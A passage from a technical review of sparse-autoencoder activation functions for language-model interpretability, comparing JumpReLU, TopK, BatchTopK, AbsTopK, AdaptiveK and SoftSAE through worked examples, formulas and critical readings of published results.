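The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off at one, so it approximates a count while still having a slope. Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues had proposed this penalty earlier in *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning*. For a direction of length one, the penalty is 0.38λ for an activation of 0.1 and 0.83λ for 0.3, but almost exactly λ for both 0.9 and 1.2. Shrinking a strong activation therefore barely lowers the penalty, while shrinking a weak one lowers it noticeably. Because the penalty has a slope, it can train the encoder directly to reduce weak activations.

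The two bandwidths are not directly comparable because the inputs have different scales. For a model as wide as Gemma 2 9B, with 3,584 dimensions, the scaling would account for a factor of about 60, but the bandwidths differ by a factor of 2,000. The Anthropic window is therefore probably much wider in practice, which means many more inputs contribute to each update.

Two further measures keep latents from dying. The penalty on inactive latents gives them a training signal even when they contribute nothing to the reconstruction. The encoder's biases also start at values that make roughly 10,000 latents fire on each input, and training then reduces that number.

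Conerly and colleagues gave no benchmarks and had not tested most of these choices individually, so it is hard to tell which matter. The two groups disagree about whether to send straight-through gradients to parameters other than the thresholds. Rajamanoharan reports that the DeepMind team tried this and found that it worked less well than using them only for the thresholds. But the team used a different penalty, so both groups may be right.

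The best evidence for the newer recipe comes from *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a 2025 post by the *Sparse but Wrong* team, who had used both methods. The post reports that the original method needed about 2 billion tokens, and that for roughly the first billion, L0 barely fell and raising λ seemed to have no effect. The team never got it to work on a toy model. With Anthropic's version, L0 responded to λ much as it does with an L1 penalty, and the toy models worked too. The narrow window may explain the slow start, since the original method lowers L0 mainly by moving the thresholds, and very few inputs move them at any step.

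In the same post, the team argues that if different latents need different thresholds, JumpReLU should in theory be better than BatchTopK, which applies one threshold to the whole dictionary at inference. They did find that JumpReLU had an advantage at high L0, but they suspect most practitioners chose BatchTopK anyway because it was much easier to train.

### Current use

Google has usually used JumpReLU in its large public collections of autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 and some layers of the 27B version. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

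*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent collection, which covers three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. He and colleagues chose JumpReLU because earlier work had found it slightly better than Gated and TopK autoencoders, and because it had worked well in Gemma Scope. They also note that it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. These reasons are reasonable, but He and colleagues did not train other designs for comparison, so they provide no new evidence for choosing JumpReLU. Two other large collections, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, use TopK.

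The training largely follows the 2024 recipe, with a bandwidth of 0.001 and target L0s of 80 and 160. Doubling L0 had little effect on the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions when it ran on the reconstructions. To test whether the latents were useful, the researchers picked one associated with refusing requests and added its direction to the model's activations. In the 4B model, this raised refusals of unsafe prompts on one test set from 68.5% to 95%, and refusals of safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%. The aim was to make the model refuse any request, so both increases count as a success, but they also suggest that the latent represents refusal in general rather than the recognition of harm.

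### Two-sided thresholds

JumpReLU still discards every negative score, so two opposite concepts need two latents even if they lie along a single line. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) introduced BiJumpReLU in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*. It gives each latent a second threshold below zero and keeps any score above the upper threshold or below the lower one. With thresholds at −0.2 and 0.2, input A becomes (1.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0, −0.4). The argument for this is that nothing in the geometry of the activation space makes a direction more natural than its opposite, so an activation function should not favour either.

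Hu and colleagues tested it on eight combinations of model and dataset, covering language and image-generation models, and it had the best reconstruction in all of them. On Gemma 2 2B with Wikipedia text, for example, it explained 97.3% of the variance, compared with 94.9% for JumpReLU and 88.7% for TopK. It also scored best on a measure of whether the directions are distinct enough, given how many are active at once, for each input to have only one sparse decomposition.

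However, the comparison did not hold L0 equal across designs, and both measures depend on L0. The researchers also trained JumpReLU with an L1 penalty instead of the L0 penalty it was designed for, which again pushes the activations to shrink. The results therefore don't show how much a second threshold would add to a JumpReLU autoencoder trained in the usual way.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test of a related design, a Gated autoencoder with two-sided thresholds. The comparison was with an ordinary Gated autoencoder that had twice as many latents, at three sites in each of two language models. At an L0 of 64, the smaller two-sided version explained nearly as much of the variance or more at every site, and its share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

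The motivating example was a latent with "pressure too high" on one side and "pressure too low" on the other. Such latents were rare. In a blinded check, the two sides of a latent seldom had identifiable opposite meanings, so much of the saving may come from packing unrelated concepts into one latent. Two-sided latents did better in interventions, where adjusting a single one could push the model in either direction. Pairs of seemingly opposite one-sided latents did not provide this control.

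## TopK and BatchTopK, which fix the number of active latents

JumpReLU fixes how high a score must be and leaves the number of active latents free. TopK does the reverse. For each input, it keeps the K highest scores, whatever their size, and sets the rest to zero:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } s_i \text{ is among the } K \text{ highest scores} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With K = 2, input A becomes (1.2, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) and B becomes (0.5, 0.45, 0, 0, 0). If the positive scores are the true strengths and the directions do not overlap, the squared error is 4% of A's squared length but 38% of B's. Raising K to 4 would remove B's error, but A would then also keep its score of 0.1, which may be only interference.

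### From handwritten digits to GPT-4

TopK is older than the interpretability work on language models. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) used it to learn features for classifying images of handwritten digits and toys. Selecting the K highest scores was the only nonlinear step in the autoencoder. Latents trained on digits responded to small pieces of a stroke when K was 100 and to longer pieces when K was 40.

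They also proved a condition under which the K highest scores belong to the right latents. Suppose an input is the exact sum of K dictionary directions of length one, with strengths from $z_1$ (the largest) down to $z_K$, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. Let μ be the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. The selection is then correct if

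$$K\mu \le \frac{z_K}{2z_1}$$

This holds because interference can lower a true score by at most $K\mu z_1$ and raise a false one by at most the same amount. The condition allows a $\mu$ of up to 0.19 for A's two strong latents, but only 0.09 for B's four latents. Language-model dictionaries are outside this guarantee. With K = 32 and equal strengths, $\mu$ could be at most 0.016, but any dictionary of 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions must contain a pair with a cosine of at least 0.036. The condition covers the worst case, so the selection may still be right most of the time.

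Gao and colleagues brought TopK to language models in 2024, with autoencoders for GPT-2 small and GPT-4.

### Training without a penalty

TopK's training loss is just the squared error. At most K latents can be active, so the loss doesn't need a sparsity penalty, which would shrink the activation values. Researchers can also choose L0 in advance instead of searching for the λ that produces it. Gao and colleagues' code also applies a ReLU to rule out negative values, but this made no visible difference to training because the K highest scores were almost always positive.

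Only the selected latents learn from an input. An unselected latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a tiny change in its score would normally leave it unselected, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is zero. A latent that rarely makes the top K therefore gets few updates while latents selected more often keep improving, and it may eventually stop firing altogether.

Makhzani and Frey had already noticed this problem with low values of K. Early training assigned a few hidden units each to a group of similar images, and later training reinforced those units and left the others "dead". To prevent this, they started at K = 100, which gave every unit a good chance of being selected, and lowered K steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

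Gao and colleagues kept K constant and added an auxiliary loss. They take the error left by the active latents, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and use the highest-scoring dead latents, typically 512 of them, to produce a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of that error. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

with α typically 1/32. The second term trains the dead latents on whatever the active ones miss. As their directions come to match it better, their scores rise, until some of them reach the top K and rejoin the ordinary competition. The extra term adds about 10% to the cost of training. By the end of training, it had eliminated almost all dead latents, though less completely in the 16-million-latent autoencoder, which the researchers could not afford to train to convergence.

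### The comparison with ReLU

On GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower squared error than ReLU with an L1 penalty at the same L0, and about the same error as Gated autoencoders. At an L0 of 128, TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size.

TopK did even better when measured by its effect on the model's predictions. With 131,072 latents, it raised GPT-2's prediction loss less at a given L0 than any other activation function tested, including Gated. When a TopK autoencoder and another autoencoder had the same squared error, the model still predicted text better from the TopK reconstruction, which suggests that TopK preserved more of what the model uses. Results on GPT-4 were similar, though Gao and colleagues were less confident in those runs.

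To test for shrinkage, they froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the activation values that minimised the error. For ReLU autoencoders, the best values were higher on average than the encoder's, as expected if the penalty had shrunk the encoder's values. For TopK, the corrections were smaller and not consistently upward or downward. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so the ReLU autoencoders must also have had worse directions or picked worse latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from their experiment with Gated autoencoders.

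Dead latents do not explain the gap, because the ReLU autoencoders had about as many as the TopK ones, or fewer. This is partly because the researchers restarted dead latents four times during training on GPT-2.

Some evidence suggests that TopK also produces better latents. Gao and colleagues looked for the single latent that best predicted the label in each of 61 classification tasks, and TopK generally did better than ReLU. They also generated short token patterns to explain each latent. The patterns for TopK matched over 1.5 times as many of a latent's firings as those for ReLU, with precision at least 0.9 times as high. This is probably because TopK removes many of the faint activations that ReLU lets through. However, the patterns can only describe very simple latents, so this result is little evidence about the more abstract ones.

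### Using a different K after training

A user may want more or fewer active latents than the autoencoder had in training. Gao and colleagues tested this by changing K without retraining. Lowering K worked well, because the strongest latents already gave a reasonable approximation. Raising it slightly reduced the error a little, but raising it further made the reconstruction substantially worse. The effect on the model's predictions was milder.

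This probably happens because training never uses the lower-ranked scores as activation values. Suppose an autoencoder trained with K = 32 gives its 100th-ranked latent a score of 0.2 on some input. That score had no effect on the loss, so there is no reason to expect it to be a good estimate of anything.

Their solution, Multi-TopK, trains on two values of K at once:

$$\mathcal{L}(K) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4K)$$

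Here $\mathcal{L}(K)$ is the squared error with K active latents. The second term was enough to prevent the deterioration at every larger K tested, but it made reconstruction at K itself slightly worse. It also allowed TopK to be replaced after training with a fixed threshold, so that the number of active latents could vary between inputs, with almost no loss. For an autoencoder trained with ordinary TopK, this replacement worked only at a lower L0 than the one used in training.

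### Latents near the cutoff

TopK compares each score with the others on the same input, so a latent can switch off because another latent's score rises. With K = 3, latent 3 is active on B because its score of 0.4 is just above latent 4's score of 0.35. A slight rewording of the text could reverse their order.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They found the latents active on a text, paraphrased the text, and checked which ones were still active. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of K. Rare latents, which fired on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, did worse as K grew:

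| | K = 32 | K = 64 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare latents still active after paraphrasing | 64.5% | 59.1% | 49.7% |
| Inputs with a gap below 0.01 at the cutoff | 10% | 27% | 54% |

The gap in the second row is the difference between the last score kept and the first one dropped. Dictionary size made little difference to the rare latents, which were much less stable than the common ones. Over the same range of K, the squared error in the largest dictionary fell from 1.35 to 0.89, so the autoencoders that reconstructed best had the least reliable rare latents. Activations near the cutoff were much more likely to disappear after paraphrasing. In one of the K = 128 autoencoders, 94% of the activations closest to the cutoff disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those farthest away.

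Adding a training term raised the rare latents' survival rate by 8.8 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction. The term keeps a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase.

It is unclear how large the problem is in well-trained autoencoders. Huang and colleagues trained on only 10 million tokens, and some rare latents may represent particular wordings, so they should turn off when the text is paraphrased. At high K, the lowest selected score was often negative, so some latents turned off because their scores fell below zero, not because other latents displaced them from the top K. The study tested only TopK, and a fixed threshold might have a similar problem, since some scores will be close to any cutoff.

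### BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues listed the fixed K as a limitation of their method and thought it would be better to fix only the average number of active latents per input. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) did this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. For a batch of $n$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times K$ highest scores across the whole batch. The auxiliary loss for dead latents stays the same.

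Suppose a batch consists of A and B. With K = 3 there are six places, and the six highest scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.35. A therefore gets two latents and B gets four. With K = 1 there are two places, and A takes both:

| | Latents on A | Latents on B | Squared error on A | Squared error on B | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| BatchTopK, K = 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
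| TopK, K = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 1.40 |
| BatchTopK, K = 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

BatchTopK allocates latents by the size of their scores, not by the complexity of the input. At K = 3, B gets more latents, which matches the intuition that it needs more because it contains more concepts. At K = 1, B gets none, because all its scores are smaller than A's second-highest. Pooling still lowers the total error in this case, because A's second latent accounts for more squared length than everything in B.

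*Priors in Time* (2025) compares the two methods using λ, the penalty for each active latent. TopK amounts to using a separate λ for each input, chosen to leave K latents active. With K = 3, it keeps latent 3 on input A, which reduces the error by 0.09, but drops latent 4 on input B, which would reduce it by 0.12. BatchTopK uses a single λ for the whole batch, so the same threshold applies to latents on every input.

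Pooling makes whether a latent is active on one input depend on the other inputs in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence after training. They record the smallest positive activation value in each of many batches and average these values to get a threshold θ. At inference, the autoencoder keeps every score above θ and sets the rest to zero. This is JumpReLU with a single threshold for the whole dictionary. The average L0 will be close to K on text like the training data, but it may differ from K on other text.

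### How much BatchTopK gains

Bussmann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a billion tokens of activations from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with K at 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK had a lower squared error than TopK on both models and usually raised the prediction loss less. With BatchTopK, the number of active latents ranged from one on some inputs to more than 80 on others.

Many of the inputs with very few active latents were the marker at the start of each text, which carries almost no information. Saving latents there cannot account for much of the gain, because with sequences of 128 tokens and K = 32, using one latent on the marker frees 31, or about a quarter of a latent for each of the other tokens. Most of the gain must come from differences between ordinary tokens.

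The results against JumpReLU were mixed. On GPT-2, BatchTopK had lower squared error and did less damage to the model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower squared error at every K but did less damage to the predictions only at K = 16. JumpReLU may also have been at a disadvantage, because *Sparse but Wrong* later found that its original training method needed about 2 billion tokens, twice as many as in this comparison. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether the latents were interpretable.

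BatchTopK does not always improve on TopK. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained both on Llama-3.1 8B with K = 32 and about 32,000 latents. TopK explained 68.07% of the variance and BatchTopK 68.03%, a negligible difference. The result comes from one layer of one model, and comparing the two was not the study's purpose, but the model is larger than either of the two that Bussmann and colleagues used.

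BatchTopK's flexibility may matter more for images, where some regions contain much more detail than others. *SAeUron* (2025) used it on an image-generating model, with an average of 32 latents for each of the 256 patches in an image. Detailed patches, often near the centre, received more latents than backgrounds. The corners also received many, which is harder to explain.

### Do large scores crowd out useful ones?

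All these methods treat latents with larger scores as more important. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) calls this the Monotonic Importance Heuristic and lists it as a limitation, because a small activation may be crucial in some contexts. BatchTopK relies on it most, since it compares scores across both latents and inputs, while JumpReLU relies on it less because each latent has its own threshold.

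Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, argue that BatchTopK creates an "activation lottery", in which latents with rare but very large scores displace more consistent and informative ones. Their alternative ranks all latents by their scores over the batch, then runs BatchTopK on only a pool of the top-ranked ones. On Pythia-160M, pools of three to five times K gave better sparse probing and less absorption than BatchTopK, but worse reconstruction.

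These results do not establish that a lottery was the problem. The most successful ranking used the sum of a latent's squared scores, which favours rare spikes. A latent that scores 10 on half of 100 inputs has a sum of 5,000, while one that scores 100 on five inputs has 50,000. Oozeer and colleagues also built artificial data to test the idea directly. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance there, but their own method trained too poorly for the planned comparison. Restricting the pool may help for some other reason, such as making the same latents serve many inputs.

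### Fixing the count for each latent

TopK fixes the number of active latents in each row of the example table. Ayonrinde's Feature Choice instead fixes the number in each column, making each latent active on the $m$ inputs in the batch where its score is highest. If $m$ = 1 and the batch is A and B, latents 1 and 2 are active on A, and latents 3 and 4 on B. Latent 5 is inactive because its score is negative on both. Feature Choice drops B's two highest scores, 0.5 and 0.45, because they belong to latents 1 and 2, which score higher on A.

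Equal quotas are unrealistic, because some concepts are much more common than others. When Ayonrinde ranked the latents in Gao and colleagues' published autoencoders by firing rate, the rates closely followed a Zipf curve, the pattern also found in word frequencies. Feature Choice therefore gives the latent of rank $i$ a quota of

$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

with α = 1 and β of about 6.8 for GPT-2 small. Compared with equal quotas, this improved the share of loss recovered by more than 10%.

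Training has two phases. The first uses Mutual Choice, which is essentially BatchTopK but was developed independently by Ayonrinde. This phase has an extra auxiliary loss for "dying" latents, those in the least active quarter that fire less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts. The second phase uses Feature Choice and drops both auxiliary losses. On GPT-2 small, both methods recovered more of the loss than TopK at the same L0.

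Ayonrinde also reports that Feature Choice leaves no dead latents, even with 34 million latents in total. The quota forces every latent to fire, so this result doesn't show that each one has learned something useful. The quota does ensure that every latent keeps receiving gradient, which gives it a chance to improve.

### AbsTopK and opposite concepts

TopK, like JumpReLU, ignores strongly negative scores. Zhu and colleagues proposed AbsTopK, which keeps the K scores furthest from zero, along with their signs. With K = 3, input A becomes (1.2, 0.9, 0, 0, −0.4), whereas TopK would keep the 0.3 instead of the −0.4. Like two-sided thresholds, AbsTopK is meant to let one latent represent a pair of opposites. Zhu and colleagues show a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

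They compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on four language models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-4B. It had the lowest reconstruction error and recovered the most loss in most settings. They also ran six SAEBench tests at two layers of each model:

| Test | Layers, out of eight, where AbsTopK scored highest |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal | 8 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 8 |
| Sparse probing | 6 |
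| RAVEL | 6 |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge of a topic) | 6 |
| Absorption | 6, with one tie |

AbsTopK came out ahead at all eight layers on two measures, both of which Chanin's audit found unreliable. Its gains over TopK in targeted probe perturbation ranged from 0.02 to 0.09, mostly below the 0.08 that Chanin suggests as a minimum for single runs. Still, noise alone would be unlikely to favour AbsTopK at all eight layers. On sparse probing, which is more reliable, TopK and JumpReLU both beat AbsTopK at one layer of Pythia-70M and one of Qwen3-4B.

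Zhu and colleagues also used single directions to make models safer. They measured safety with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and any loss of general knowledge with MMLU. They compared the results with difference-in-means, a strong baseline that subtracts the average activation on one set of labelled examples from the average on another. At one layer of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the HarmBench score from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK and 80.6 for difference-in-means. At the other three layers tested, difference-in-means scored up to one point higher than AbsTopK. AbsTopK preserved general knowledge at least as well at all four layers. This is a good result for a method that learns its directions without labels, though finding the right latent still requires some knowledge of the concept.

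The settings were unusual, however. K was about a tenth of the model's width, or 256 for Qwen3-4B, far more than the 32 or 64 common elsewhere. In the reconstruction tests, the researchers set JumpReLU's threshold by hand to vary sparsity, which removes its main advantage.

The reconstruction gain also failed to replicate in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which found that AbsTopK reconstructed worse than TopK on both Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict. AbsTopK's worse reconstruction is odd because allowing negative values effectively doubles the number of available directions without adding parameters. It is also unclear how many latents behave like the "man" and "woman" example, since such pairs were rare in Wieciech and colleagues' two-sided autoencoders.

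## Models that predict how many latents each input needs

TopK gives every input the same K, whether it has two dominant scores, like A, or four similar ones, like B. BatchTopK lets the number of latents vary, but only according to how many scores exceed a cutoff shared by all inputs. Three newer designs still select the highest scores on each input, but first calculate a K for that input, ideally two for A and four for B.

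The best K depends on whether the goal is to reconstruct the input or to interpret the network. Ayonrinde argued that tokens that are harder to reconstruct should get more latents. Someone trying to interpret a network would rather have one latent for each concept in the input. These two numbers can differ because a concept with no latent of its own may take several latents to reconstruct.

### Estimating K from the input's length

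Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, proposed a method that needs no extra network. If an input is a sum of perpendicular directions of length one, its squared length equals the sum of the squared activation values:

$$\|x\|^2 = \sum_i z_i^2$$

If the directions are only nearly perpendicular, the two sides are approximately equal. Lee and colleagues call this estimate Approximate Feature Activation (AFA). Their activation function, top-AFA, ranks the latents by score and chooses the K that brings the square root of the right-hand side closest to the input's length. An extra loss term trains the autoencoder to make these two values match.

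The paper proves a bound on the error of this approximation, but the bound is too loose to help in practice. With the 12,288 latents used on GPT-2 small, it limits the sum of squares only if no two directions have a cosine above about 0.00008, but any dictionary of that size in GPT-2's 768 dimensions must contain a pair with a cosine of at least 0.035. The approximation may still be good on typical inputs, where positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

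Even an exact match would not give the number of concepts. Lee and colleagues show that the squared length approximates the number of active latents if every activation is 0 or 1. But activations can take other values, and one activation of 2 adds as much to the squared length as four activations of 1.

Top-AFA has another problem on the example inputs. If the positive scores are the true strengths and the directions do not overlap, it keeps every latent with a positive score, just as plain ReLU does, because each one improves the match. Input A then has a length of 1.53. Its two strongest latents already account for a length of 1.50, but top-AFA also keeps the other two because they bring the total closer to 1.53. It keeps four latents on B as well.

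This may partly explain why top-AFA uses so many latents. The results for layer 6 of GPT-2 small were:

| | Average L0 | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 256 | 256 | 0.0264 |
| TopK, K = 512 | 512 | 0.0089 |
| TopK, K = 1,024 | 1,023 | 0.00017 |
| top-AFA, loss weight 1/128 | 315 | 0.1321 |
| top-AFA, loss weight 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.0291 |
| top-AFA, loss weight 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.00016 |
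| top-AFA, loss weight 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.00019 |

Lee and colleagues recommend a weight of 1/32, at which top-AFA has almost the same error as TopK does with half as many latents. At the other two layers they tested, TopK with K = 1,024 had a lower error than top-AFA at this weight. An L0 of 2,037 is more than twice the number of input dimensions. With that many latents, a nearly perfect reconstruction is unsurprising, and the result would be hard for a person to read as a short list of concepts.

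The method was meant to remove the need to tune K, but the loss weight now controls sparsity much as K did. Changing this weight moved L0 from 315 to 2,344, and at an L0 of 315 the error was five times that of TopK with 256 latents.

### AdaptiveK and the complexity of a text

Yao, Zhang and Du (2026), in *AdaptiveK*, set K according to how complex a text is. They had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, rate 260,000 passages on a scale from 0 to 10. They then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the studied model's activation vector at the last token of each passage. The probe is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, fitted by ridge regression, which discourages large weights. An S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, turns the predicted rating $c$ into K:

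$$K = 20 + \frac{300}{1 + e^{-6(c/10 - 0.5)}}$$

The formula for K has limits of 20 and 320, but ratings between 0 and 10 produce values only from 34 to 306. A set of discussion questions about a novel had a predicted rating of 5.39 and got K = 187. A passage full of mathematical notation had a predicted rating of 8.91 and got K = 294.

The probe's predictions matched GPT-4.1-mini's ratings fairly well on all eight language models, with rank correlations from 0.76 on Pythia-70M to 0.85 on Qwen3-8B. On Pythia-70M, a small neural network did only slightly better, at 0.77, so a linear probe captures most of the available information that predicts the ratings.

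The table gives the average K for passages in each rating band. The last row gives the K that the formula would produce for a rating in the middle of the band if the probe made no errors.

| | Rank correlation | 0–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 | 6–8 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.76 | 140 | 165 | 184 | 223 | 269 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.81 | 112 | 151 | 178 | 228 | 275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 99 | 143 | 177 | 232 | 279 |
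| No probe error | 1 | 45 | 89 | 170 | 251 | 295 |

The simplest texts get at least twice as many latents as the formula is meant to give them, because an imperfect probe's predictions are too close to the average. The rise from left to right follows from the formula, so it doesn't show that complex texts need more latents. Showing that would require AdaptiveK to reconstruct better than a similar autoencoder with a fixed K.

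Yao and colleagues compared AdaptiveK with seven other designs: ReLU with an L1 penalty, a refined version of that design, Gated, p-annealing, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so the first few latents must give a rough reconstruction without the rest. They did not include JumpReLU. At similar L0, AdaptiveK had the lowest squared error and explained the most variance on all the models.

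However, another of their experiments suggests that the varying K was not the reason. They changed the steepness of the curve on Gemma 2 2B, which controls how strongly K responds to the predicted rating:

| Steepness | Range of K | Average K | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143–225 | 188 | 73.8% |
| 6 (the default) | 96–291 | 214 | 74.3% |
| 12 | 58–315 | 232 | 74.2% |

Going from 2 to 6 made the range more than twice as wide, but it also added 26 latents to the average. In a separate test, raising the upper limit on K added 99 latents and 2.5 percentage points of variance explained. At that rate, 26 extra latents would account for about 0.65 points, more than the 0.5 gained here. Making K respond more strongly to complexity therefore seems to have improved reconstruction little, if at all.

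AdaptiveK's lead over the other designs must then have come mostly from something else, possibly how quickly each design learns. Each autoencoder trained on only 250,000 activation vectors, one from the last token of each training passage, which is about 122 updates at a batch size of 2,048. The SAEBench autoencoders trained on 500 million tokens, 2,000 times as many. AdaptiveK might keep its lead with more training, but we can't tell from these results.

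AdaptiveK's loss also contains an L1 term, although the paper presents the design as a way to avoid the shrinkage that L1 causes. The term seems to do little harm. On Gemma 2 2B, the reconstructions averaged 92% of the input's length, and their cosine similarity to the input averaged 0.91. An unbiased reconstruction with that similarity would be about 91% as long as the input.

The results on concepts are mixed. AdaptiveK did much better than the other designs at spurious correlation removal, one of the two measures that Chanin's audit found unreliable. Matryoshka was slightly ahead on sparse probing, a more reliable measure. AdaptiveK's absorption score on Gemma 2 2B was 0.014, lower than those of the published SAEBench autoencoders, but the huge difference in training data makes this comparison hard to interpret.

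Yao and colleagues argue that their method saves computation because one training run replaces a search over several values of K. But researchers still have to set the range of K by hand, and that range largely determines the average K. Doubling the upper limit from 320 to 640 raised the average from 214 to 415.

The complexity that GPT-4.1-mini rated is also quite different from the number of concepts in a text. Its instructions covered six aspects of the text, including rare words, long sentences and the background knowledge a reader needs. The number of distinct concepts was one of five points under "conceptual density", which made up 25% of the rating. A short list of unrelated everyday things could contain many concepts and still get a low rating.

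The rating also describes a whole passage, whereas an activation vector belongs to one token. If a physics article ends on a comma, the probe learns to predict a high rating from the vector at that comma. The model may represent much of the article there, but the method doesn't check how much.

### SoftSAE and a learned K

*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict K from the input, using the reconstruction error as the guide instead of complexity ratings. The network's output passes through a sigmoid and is multiplied by an upper limit on K, set to twice the intended average.

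The SoftSAE paper describes the variation in BatchTopK's number of active latents per input as largely incidental, because several high scores may reflect redundant latents or noise. But SoftSAE can respond to such an input only by lowering K. It still selects latents by rank, so two redundant latents with the highest scores would both stay active.

Training the predictor is difficult because K is a whole number. A tiny change in the prediction usually leaves the same latents active, so the error has no slope for training to follow. SoftSAE gets around this with a soft top-k operator from Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *LapSum*. The operator gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1 instead of switching it on or off:

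$$p_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-(s_i - b)/t} & \text{if } s_i > b \\ \tfrac{1}{2}e^{(s_i - b)/t} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $b$ is whatever value makes the weights add up to K, which no longer has to be a whole number. A score at the threshold gets a weight of ½. The temperature $t$ controls how gradual the change is, and as it approaches zero the operator becomes ordinary TopK. With $t$ = 0.05, the weights on input B are:

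| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, scores after ReLU | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0 | |
| Weights, K = 2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Weights, K = 3 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 3 |

During training, the autoencoder multiplies each score by its weight. A small increase in K slightly raises every weight, especially for scores near the threshold. The reconstruction error therefore changes smoothly with K, and the predictor can be trained using the slope, which shows whether a higher K would reduce the error.

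Without a cost, the predictor would simply learn to raise K towards its limit. The loss therefore includes a penalty on the average K over a batch, $\bar{K}$, when it exceeds a target $K_{\text{target}}$:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta(\bar{K} - K_{\text{target}})}\right)$$

This function, softplus, is a smooth version of ReLU. With β = 5 and a target of 80, the penalty is about 0.001 at an average of 79, 0.14 at 80 and 1 at 81. An ordinary ReLU would have a kink at 80, where training is supposed to settle. The small penalty just below the target also helps, because models trained without this margin tended to use too many latents afterwards.

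With soft weights, a thousand latents weighted at 0.01 each add only 10 to the sum, but together they can carry a lot of information. Stępień and colleagues found that the autoencoder could store information this way, and that this information would be lost when ordinary TopK replaced the soft version. They therefore freeze the predictor, round K and use hard selection for the last 6,000 of 40,000 training steps on CLIP (a model that relates images to text) and the last 10,000 of about 146,000 on Gemma 2 2B. This gives the encoder and decoder time to adapt to the rule they will use after training.

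### How SoftSAE compares with a fixed K

On CLIP, SoftSAE reconstructed about as well as TopK. With a target of 140 latents, SoftSAE used 149 and explained 93.5% of the variance, while TopK explained 93.3% with 140. Judging by its results at other values of K, TopK would have explained about 93.8% with 149. BatchTopK explained 94.3% with 153.

The tests on Gemma 2 2B also covered concepts. These are the results for two of the five targets:

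| | L0 | Variance explained | Absorption (lower is better) | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted probe perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 80** | | | | | |
| TopK | 80 | 88.2% | 0.159 | 0.101 | 0.026 |
| BatchTopK | 76 | 88.2% | 0.116 | 0.111 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka | 75 | 86.9% | 0.015 | 0.203 | 0.065 |
| SoftSAE | 74 | 87.4% | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.017 |
| **Target 320** | | | | | |
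| TopK | 320 | 92.7% | 0.048 | 0.131 | 0.174 |
| BatchTopK | 302 | 92.8% | 0.072 | 0.145 | 0.062 |
| Matryoshka | 297 | 91.4% | 0.110 | 0.210 | 0.178 |
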